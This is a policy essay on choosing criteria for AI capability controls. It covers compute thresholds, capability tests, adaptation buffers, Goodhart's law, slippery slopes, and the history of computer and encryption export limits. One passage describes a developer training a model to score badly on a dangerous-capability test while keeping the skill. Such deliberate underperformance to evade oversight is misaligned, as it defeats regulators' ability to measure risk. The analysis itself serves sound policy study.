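# Criteria for bounding AI capability controls: which boundaries last

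## Why a narrow control on AI needs a boundary

A capability control is a rule that restricts building, releasing or using artificial intelligence (AI) models because of a specific hazardous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. The same model may also write software, tutor students and answer a vaccine researcher's questions, so the rule's drafters have to specify which models it covers. The property they use to decide this is called the control's criterion. Governments have tried several criteria, including the amount of computation used to develop a model, its score on tests of dangerous ability, and how it reaches users.

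A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists largely of weights, a vast collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its developer sets those numbers through training, which means running data through the model and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights to improve the result. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep them on company servers and sell access. Keeping the weights private does not fully contain a model's abilities, because a competitor can train a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Through this process, called distillation, the smaller model gains much of the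 larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

People who worry about the misuse of AI disagree about where to focus their efforts. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for nonproliferation, which means keeping hazardous AI out of most hands. They argue that if AI with the skills of a hacker or virologist became widespread, rogue groups could cause a catastrophe much more easily. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft, and building in safeguards that make a model less likely to help an attacker. For them, releasing a model with an expert virologist's skill would cross a red line.

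The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning for AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described the aim more precisely as reducing the expected damage from a given capability at a given degree of spread.

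The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broad case for putting resilience first in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform the economy but will take decades to do so, because firms and institutions have to reorganise before they can use it well. The productivity gains from electric power took nearly forty years to appear, and came only when factory owners redesigned the whole plant around it. Slow adoption does not protect against a terrorist, who has no organisation to reform. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and argue about misuse on other grounds.

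One objection to nonproliferation is that it is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states can easily afford the cost, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making it easier for everyone else. Inspectors can watch a few giant data centres, but once training is cheap they can't watch every place where someone might train a model. A nonproliferation regime would therefore have to grow more intrusive just to stay equally effective. The other objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a society relies on keeping models scarce, one theft of weights or one breakthrough in cheap training removes its main defence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather fund early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, require reports of adverse events and give defenders AI tools. They also cautiously favour open models and more competition, but concede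 that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

So far resilience exists more in proposals than in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves find the American government's record underwhelming. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, also give a reason to doubt Kapoor and Narayanan's view that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials, will still work when the terrorist has an AI model. DNA screening looks for matches with known pathogens, but protein language models, which generate protein sequences much as a chatbot generates text, can propose proteins that match none of them. Feldman and Feldman still favour resilience, by which they mean designing countermeasures in days and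 manufacturing them in weeks. But they admit that a treatment has to meet more constraints than a pathogen does, and that the United States lacks the factories and approval procedures for such a response. Anyone who puts resilience first therefore has some reason to want a few hazardous abilities kept scarce while these defences are being built.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner develops this middle position in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees with them that AI could soon make mass-casualty attacks easier and that society is not ready, but she disagrees about what restriction can achieve. Her argument starts from the cost of training. Although the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of reproducing any particular level of performance falls steeply once somebody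 has reached it. She writes that a high-end gaming chip can often handle a task only a couple of years after it needed a world-class computing cluster.

A policy can target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at a given time, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to limit how many rivals can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips can focus on a few huge, conspicuous projects. A fixed-capability target covers one level of capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, however cheap that level becomes. Over time, more models reach it, and they need less hardware. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She considers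 misuse by terrorists a fixed-capability problem. Export controls on chips may hinder a rival's giant cluster, but they will not stop someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement.

One objection is that the frontier still matters, because defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this will work to some extent in some cases. For example, software companies could use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But somebody has to install the repairs, and many of the defences on her list, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, don't need AI.

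She calls the interval available for this work an adaptation buffer. It opens when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and closes when the ability is widely available:

$$B = t_{\text{wide}} - t_{\text{forecast}}$$

Limited restrictions lengthen the buffer by moving $t_{\text{wide}}$ later. Toner's example is companies' existing practice of keeping their newest models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by making it start earlier. Her example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. In her view, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already started in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of that ability.

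A formal model shows what the extra time has to accomplish. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), selected defenders get a new AI model at once, the public gets it at a scheduled time $\tau$, and adversaries may acquire an equivalent on their own at some random time $T_S$. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish deploying their protection, at time $T_P$, before either of the other two events:

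$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

Suppose that $T_P$ and $T_S$ are independent and exponentially distributed, with rates $\mu$ and $\lambda_S$ (so that defenders need $1/\mu$ on average). The chance of success is then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

If defenders and adversaries each need a year on average and public release comes after a year, the figure is 43 per cent. Withholding the model for a second year raises it only to 49 per cent, and no delay can raise it above 50. Halving the time defenders need, with release still after one year, raises it to 63 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative. The calculation leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, which would shorten the head start, and protection that other defenders obtain for themselves before the release, which would work in the other direction. Still, the arithmetic supports Toner's emphasis,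 because restriction achieves little if nobody uses the time quickly. The paper also describes an "access inversion", in which adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, so withholding a model gives adversaries longer effective access to such abilities than defenders have.

How long the buffer lasts is in dispute, partly because people measure different things. Toner's couple of years is the time until a gaming chip is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that it takes a few months at most until the public can get a comparable model by any route. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. So the lag can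 differ between abilities even within cybersecurity, and a general figure for how far open models trail the frontier may mislead someone who wants to control one particular ability.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail if several new threats arrive at once, or if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is far less confident that adaptation would protect against AI systems that escape human control.

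### The parts of a control

A restriction meant to lengthen the buffer needs four things: a hazard to prevent, a criterion that picks out the models, a duty for those responsible for them, and someone with the authority to move the line. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, has all four. The hazard is catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The criterion is training compute above a set figure, and the strictest rules apply only to developers with large revenues. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Michelle Lopes Maldonado compares the authority to move the line in California and Europe in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The California statute requires only an annual reassessment, whereas the European Commission can itself amend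 the compute line in the EU's AI Act.

These parts can vary separately, and a new criterion can change what a law covers even when the hazard stays the same. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed changed the criterion from the content of the text to the knowledge of the person sharing it, and covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

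The duty a criterion imposes matters just as much, because it determines how much harm a mistake does. Some criteria only trigger scrutiny, such as testing. If one of these catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. The EU's compute threshold works partly this way, since it creates a presumption of systemic risk that a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A criterion that forbids something has to be much more accurate. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, including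 Americans.

### Five criteria

A rule can apply to what goes into a model, to the finished model, or to its use and release. Five criteria cover most of the rules and proposals.

| Where it attaches | Criterion | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute | California's SB 53 covers models above a set number of operations |
| Inputs | Type of training data | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had a lower reporting line for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
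| Finished model | Measured dangerous capabilities | Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, classified cyber tests identify "covered frontier models" |
| Use | Intended use | Colorado's statute on automated decision-making applies to how people use a system |
| Release | Deployment channel | The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models |

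The Colorado statute covers issues such as discrimination and the misuse of data rather than weapons, but it shows what a rule about use can look like.

Sceptics doubt that any of these boundaries will stay where legislators set them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short restriction may help defenders, but ask whether its supporters would also restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They expect the demands to escalate as capabilities advance unless supporters name a stopping point. Events in 2026 gave this view some support. Trump's order set up a voluntary scheme and disclaimed mandatory licensing, yet the directive to Anthropic came ten days later, and by the end of the month OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto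 Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, reaches the same conclusion.

Uren expects restriction to fail for the opposite reason. He thinks everyone will soon be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that governments should focus on securing networks instead of guarding models. A supporter of limited controls has to answer both objections. For each of the five criteria, the question is whether it lets a control stay narrow and still work, or whether the control will be broadened or abandoned.

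## Four tests of whether a boundary will last

Suppose a town bars lorries heavier than ten tonnes from an old bridge because heavier loads could crack it. If the town has no scales, or weighing a lorry takes an hour, neither the police nor the drivers can tell who may cross. The rule then lacks administrability, which requires that a regulator and the people it regulates can tell, in time and at bearable cost, which side of the line something is on. A haulier who tampers with the scales is gaming the rule, because the reading changes while the load on the bridge stays the same. A haulier circumvents the rule by splitting the cargo among three nine-tonne vans and sending them across nose to tail. Each van's reading is accurate, but their combined weight on the bridge exceeds ten tonnes. Expansion happens if the council, now that it owns scales, lowers the limit to five tonnes to please residents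 who dislike the noise.

A developer could game a capability control by training its model to do badly on the biology test that decides whether the control applies, without losing the skill being tested. A terrorist could circumvent the same control by downloading a comparable model from a country that has no such control. Better measurement can stop the developer, but even a perfect test of the developer's model would not stop the terrorist from using the other one.

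The four tests are administrability and resistance to gaming, circumvention and expansion. Rules can also shrink. The town might exempt dairies, then builders, until most heavy lorries hold a permit. Supporters of a narrow control have as much reason to fear this erosion as they have to fear expansion, because the hazard returns while people still believe the law deals with it.

### Administrability

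A speed limit fixes the law's content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed leaves a court to supply the content afterwards. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard, and Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice between them largely as a matter of cost. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to study the question in advance. A standard costs more to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable, and the court has to work it out afresh. If a rule costs $F$ more to write and saves $c$ each time somebody applies it, it becomes the cheaper choice once the number of cases $n$ is large enough:

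$$n > \frac{F}{c}$$

Speeding produces millions of cases, so a precise speed limit soon recovers the cost of the study used to set it. A precise line for the most capable AI models would apply to far fewer cases, because only a few companies make them. If it cost $10 million for experts to set the line, and the line saved $500,000 per model, recovering the cost would take twenty models. By then the line might be out of date, and the regulator would have to pay for a new one.

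That favours a standard, but Kaplow's other consideration favours a rule, because people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall the weights if a court later finds their release unreasonable. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A legislature that finds one number too crude can write a more detailed rule in advance, without leaving everything to later judgement.

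In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) examine what an AI regulator can measure. They define a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value. The quantity may describe the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making the model, the model itself (such as its skill at finding software flaws) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). For each, they consider when anyone can first know it, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

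A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up its budget, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to verify the figure. Risk tests can't be run until the model exists, though an outsider with access can repeat them. The number of users becomes clear only after release, and for an open-weight model even the developer may not know it. This timing limits what a law can require, because a developer who learns after release that a law covers its model can hardly go back and change how it chose the training data.

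Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise exempt themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies do nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they are exempt or breaking the law.

Their default advice is to choose the quantity closest to the law's purpose. For a law against misuse, that means testing for the dangerous ability. They advise against generic measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model while a huge one may only be experimenting with AI. They would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. But they concede that nobody has settled which risk tests are reliable, so the quantity closest to the purpose is among the harder ones to administer.

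Even a sound classification may become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It says findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. That would make classifications more accurate, but developers and regulators would have to keep redoing them.

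### Gaming

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. This problem affects any control that relies on a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it can arise. The paper describes a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a measure $M$, and sorts cases by whether $M$ passes a threshold.

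The simplest variant, which they call regressional, needs no cheating at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will usually be less able than their height suggests. In the same way, suppose a test score is a model's true danger plus random error:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

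If danger and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a model that scores two units above average is expected to be only one unit more dangerous than average. Any threshold on the score will therefore cover some fairly harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

In extremal cases, the relation between measure and goal breaks down outside the range where people observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A regulator who calibrates a test on this year's models runs the same risk with next year's. In causal cases, the regulator's own action breaks the relation. Planners who put windmills wherever a map shows strong winds may build so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong.

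Gaming belongs to the adversarial variant, in which other people respond to the regulator's choice of measure. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis, someone finds and starts to change a factor that affects the measure but that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. For example, until a law depends on the number of employees, owners have no legal reason to split one firm into two. Data from before the law will therefore make the measure look more reliable than it will be afterwards.

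*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing hard on a measure can become useless for the goal or actively harmful to it, depending on the tail of the gap between the two, that is, on how likely very large gaps are. A regulator choosing a proxy should therefore consider how far a determined developer could push the reading away from the risk, as well as how closely the two match on average.

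French labour law shows how strongly organisations respond to a threshold. Many of its obligations begin when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They took a standard economic model, in which more talented managers run larger firms, and added a cost that starts at 50 employees. They estimated that this cost must equal a 2.3 per cent tax on labour to explain the sizes and productivity of real firms. Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, independently found that the distribution of firm sizes was distorted, with many firms at exactly 49 employees. Their model includes a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50, as well as a continuing payroll tax.

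If such a modest cost produces a visible cluster, an AI control that could delay or forbid a launch should produce a stronger reaction. But the cluster alone doesn't prove gaming. A firm that really has 49 employees has reported its size honestly, even though its workers miss out on the protections. Similarly, a developer that stays below a threshold may have built a less dangerous model, in which case the control has worked. The developer has gamed the control only if staying below the threshold didn't reduce the risk.

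The cluster's economic cost is also much harder to establish than its existence. In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 per cent of GDP if wages adjust freely, but above 5 per cent if wages can't fall. In both cases, workers lost the most and small firms gained.

### Circumvention

People can circumvent a law even when every measurement it relies on is accurate. For example, a user might combine two small models that the law rightly treats as harmless, and together they do what neither could do alone. This differs from gaming the measurement, as when a company divides one project between two subsidiaries so that each reports half of it.

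A control can last despite some of this. Toner's adaptation buffer needs only a delay, so a slow route around the control may do little damage. It also matters who can use the route. If a control is meant to stop a lone terrorist, a route that requires a well-funded laboratory may be tolerable, but a free download is not. A regulator can therefore judge a control's resistance by how much time, money and skill the people it is meant to stop would need to use the easiest uncovered route.

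### Expansion

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that demands for restriction will escalate is a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments have a poor reputation, partly because people who make them seldom explain how one step would cause the next. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) explains how this can happen. It defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The risk depends on whether enough other people will want to stop at A, not on how clearly someone can distinguish A from B.

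In his main example, A is a network of street cameras whose tapes the police soon reuse, and B adds face recognition and permanent archives. The argument needs three premises:

- 20 per cent of voters oppose all such cameras, 20 per cent want A but not B, and 60 per cent want B but would accept A.
- Of those who favour A or B in principle, 30 per cent would vote against any cameras because of the expense.
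- A proposal needs about 55 per cent to pass.

At the start, A passes with 56 per cent of the vote, while B would fail with 42 per cent. Once the town has paid for the cameras, nobody objects to B because of the expense, and it passes with 60 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, yet the voters who wanted only A have helped bring about the outcome they like least. An office that tests AI models for biological risk could have a similar effect, because its staff, secure computers and access to unreleased models would make it cheaper to test for anything else.

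Several of Volokh's other mechanisms also work without any change in people's values. Some voters would prefer no law on a subject but think a flouted law is even worse than an enforced one, so they support stricter enforcement once A is in force and people evade it. Legislators can then present the next extension as closing a loophole. Other voters would accept no burden or an equal burden on everyone, but object to a law that burdens one group and spares another. A control on one company's models but not its rival's would invite that objection. Courts may also abandon a fine distinction because it is too much trouble to apply.

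Laws can change attitudes too. People with little time to study a subject may take a law's existence as evidence that its premise is sound. Volokh expects this more often where the subject is complex and many people have no strong views, so it is likely to happen with AI. People may also infer a broader premise than the legislature intended. They could interpret a law allowing cameras to photograph drivers who run red lights as approval of catching traffic offenders, or of recording everybody in public. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* also stresses justifications, because actions in law and public policy usually require them. A control that Congress justified by a model's ability to help a novice grow smallpox would be harder to extend than one it justified by the dangers of advanced AI in general.

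The remaining mechanisms concern attention and power. Voters and journalists pay little attention to small changes, so several can add up to a large one that the public would have rejected. A new agency's employees and beneficiaries gain a stake in its growth. And a movement that has just won looks powerful, which makes legislators reluctant to oppose its next proposal.

A first step often doesn't lead to the next, however, and Volokh explains why. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want A and 30 per cent want B, and both outer groups prefer A to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join one side to adopt A and then the other to block B. In the camera example, A leads to B only because some voters like A least. They think a town that has paid for cameras might as well make full use of them. Anyone who predicts that a narrow AI control will spread for this reason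 has to show that enough people like the narrow control least. Volokh also accepts that refusing A can backfire if a public that wants something done then demands B. He concludes that the slippery-slope objection can't always be decisive, since almost any law could be the first step to a worse one.

Volokh's vote shares are hypothetical, so they show how slippage can happen but not how often. In real cases, it is hard to tell whether one step led to the next. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recalls that in 1993 a health official in Princeton denied that there was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later enacted a ban covering restaurants and taverns. But public opinion about smoking was changing in many places, and the commission might have enacted the ban without the earlier step.

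Volokh's mechanisms also suggest some protections. The town could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, which would keep B expensive. A constitutional right against B would let people support A with less fear that it would lead to B. Similarly, Congress could forbid an AI testing office to use its access to models for anything other than its statutory purpose.

Being conspicuous also helps protect a boundary. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet somebody in New York if they couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. An answer didn't have to be the best one, as long as each person expected the other to expect it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and used the idea to explain restraint in war. Two enemies can both understand "no gas" without negotiating,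 but to allow "some gas" they would have to agree on how much and where.

The same logic can help people who want different amounts of AI regulation agree on where to stop. A conspicuous line also makes a breach easy to see, so a series of small changes is less likely to go unnoticed. It protects less well against the camera slope, where a majority votes to allow face recognition even though everybody can see how it differs from plain cameras. A conspicuous line can also be in the wrong place, since a model's danger doesn't necessarily jump at a round number.

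### Drift

A law can also expand without anyone amending it. Bommasani and colleagues mention an American labour law that exempts businesses with annual revenue below 500,000 dollars from certain record-keeping duties. Unless Congress raises that figure, inflation will push more small businesses over it. If the quantity in a law grows by a factor $g$ each year, and the line starts at $r$ times the ordinary value, ordinary cases will reach the line after

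$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years. A line set at 100 times the ordinary value lasts about ten years if the quantity grows by 58 per cent a year, but little more than three if it quadruples.

Opponents can fight a proposed amendment, but drift can widen a law without any proposal or vote, and they may not notice until the law already covers them. The usual remedy is to let a regulator adjust the threshold, but the regulator could also use that power to widen the law. Bommasani and colleagues would go further and let policymakers replace the quantity being measured, because changing the threshold doesn't help once that quantity no longer tracks the risk.

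A control expands when it reaches models that don't pose the hazard it was meant to address, not whenever it covers more models. If a hundred models can help a novice make smallpox, a control that covers all hundred still serves its original purpose, though it costs more to enforce. A fixed resource threshold can cause expansion and erosion together. Dangerous models can fall below it as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer resources, and harmless models may grow past it.

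### Conflicts between the tests

A precise numerical threshold is easy to apply and easy to game because everyone knows where it is. A developer whose model is just above the threshold can work out the smallest change that would bring it below. A standard such as "models that pose a serious risk of mass casualties" gives the developer no exact target and lets a regulator consider more than the reported figure. But it also lets the next regulator interpret "serious" more broadly. Volokh observes that when a legal test is vague at its edges, people tend to accept any decision within a range that seems reasonable. A series of such decisions can move the test far from its original meaning without any single decision attracting much criticism.

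Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming. Regulators could do this by hiding the test questions or changing them often, but developers would then find it harder to predict whether the control would apply. They would lose much of the advance notice that Kaplow counts in favour of rules.

Closing every route around a control tends to broaden it. To stop the convoy of vans, the town would have to regulate vans, and perhaps eventually the number of cars on the bridge. A control on AI developers might likewise have to extend to the websites that host models, the companies that rent out computers and the people who modify downloaded copies. A legislature that wants a narrow control therefore has to accept that some routes around it will stay open.

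## How earlier technical thresholds fared: computers, encryption, chips and chemicals

American controls on computer exports ran into all four problems within about ten years. Engineers use powerful computers to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so in the 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to customers in China, India or Russia. Exporters used an official formula to calculate a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

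### Computers

In January 1996 the US government set two licensing thresholds for computer exports to a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines of 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) or more to military customers there, and machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed these limits several times. It reported that a study behind the 1996 decision had found that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become less and less effective, and discredit export controls in general.

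The export control threshold for computers rose to 28,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in August 2000, and from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold almost a thousandfold in eight years, so it more than doubled each year on average.

Officials chose each figure by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they picked 28,000. For the 2002 increase they relied on industry representatives, who said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers. The President's report to Congress named ten companies as makers of these servers, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one. Defense Department officials told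 GAO that the administration had based the figure on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on what foreign armed forces could do with the machines.

The hazard, meanwhile, had not changed. In 2001 the agency in charge of America's nuclear weapons programme concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers, but the new limit was nineteen times that level. In Toner's terms, a control on a fixed capability had become a control on the frontier. Keeping the limit at 10,000 MTOPS might not have worked either, since manufacturers expected to sell single processors of 6,100 MTOPS by the end of 2000. A 1998 statute required the President to tell Congress about every potential military use of the newly decontrolled computers, but the justification for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of the 172 applications that a government-sponsored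 study had identified.

Buyers could also get round the limit by linking ordinary computers into clusters, some of which had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the control system ineffective because it assessed machines one at a time, and included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. The State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis found that they did not match a purpose-built machine. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought clusters were harder to run than to build, because their owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would automate.

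The measure itself was poor. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. It also counted the short operations that cheap chips use for multimedia, which could make an office machine look twice as good at scientific work as it was. But Congress had written MTOPS into law, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that only a new statute could remove it. The replacement arrived in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, called adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights each processor by type:

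$$\text{APP} = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the speed of processor $i$ in trillions of operations per second. The weight $w_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit some military work especially well, and 0.3 for all others. With the threshold at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one only above 2.5 trillion. This measure was a better proxy, but officials still had to decide where to set the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that auditors could not tell from the records why officials had chosen 0.75. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and the new threshold removed the licence requirement for all but one of them.

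Officials kept raising the main threshold but forgot about others. A provision on handling licence applications still used a figure of 500 MTOPS, which the Bureau of Industry and Security admits it "repeatedly overlooked". The threshold for anti-terrorism controls was 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the Intel 386 processor from 1985. The bureau converted that threshold to the new unit in 2006 without raising it. By then almost any computer on sale exceeded it, so the anti-terrorism controls had expanded even as the rising main threshold weakened controls on faster machines.

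### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key is 65,536 ($2^{16}$) times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. After the Second World War the US government classed encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

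Key length is one of the easiest criteria to administer, but it did not separate military from civilian use. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare it with sorting guns by calibre. That works for guns because civilians have no use for artillery, but a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a general's. The 40-bit limit served neither businesses nor intelligence agencies well. A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, too soon for a company protecting its product plans. Yet if even a few per cent of the world's messages had used such keys, intelligence agencies would have struggled, because their equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second.

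In September 1998 the US government raised the limit on encryption exports to 56-bit keys. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more. In January 1999 a purpose-built machine, working with a network of volunteers' computers, found a 56-bit key in less than a day.

The export control also weakened the encryption sold inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so it sold the weaker one at home too. Diffie and Landau think this domestic effect came to matter to the government at least as much as the foreign one. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules. But in 1996 a National Research Council panel with many former officials also concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

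Several pressures ended the export limit. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and programmers around the world shared open-source software that had no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces wanted to buy secure commercial products instead of paying for custom ones. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration gave way before the full House voted. Diffie and Landau still credit the policy with forty successful years out of fifty.

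The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed American companies to sell encryption of any key length to customers other than governments, usually after a technical review. Companies could sell mass-market products to foreign governments too, except in embargoed countries. Anyone who published source code for free use only had to send the bureau a copy or a web address. The buyer and the method of distribution now mattered more than the strength of the encryption. It was unclear whether a partly state-owned telephone company counted as a government, but the new boundary survived an early attempt to tighten it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, found no support in Congress and dropped the idea within weeks.

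### Published code as speech

The encryption rules also raised a constitutional problem, because a program is text as well as a tool. Philip Zimmermann's email program Pretty Good Privacy used keys far longer than the rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in a scannable typeface. The government did not object. Its rules exempted printed code, though the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence.

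Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any text into a short fingerprint. He wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that could turn such a function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, or even to publish the same instructions in English. He sued in 1995.

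In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, much as economists use graphs. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that a speaker needed official permission in advance. She found this one unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and no court could review a refusal. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

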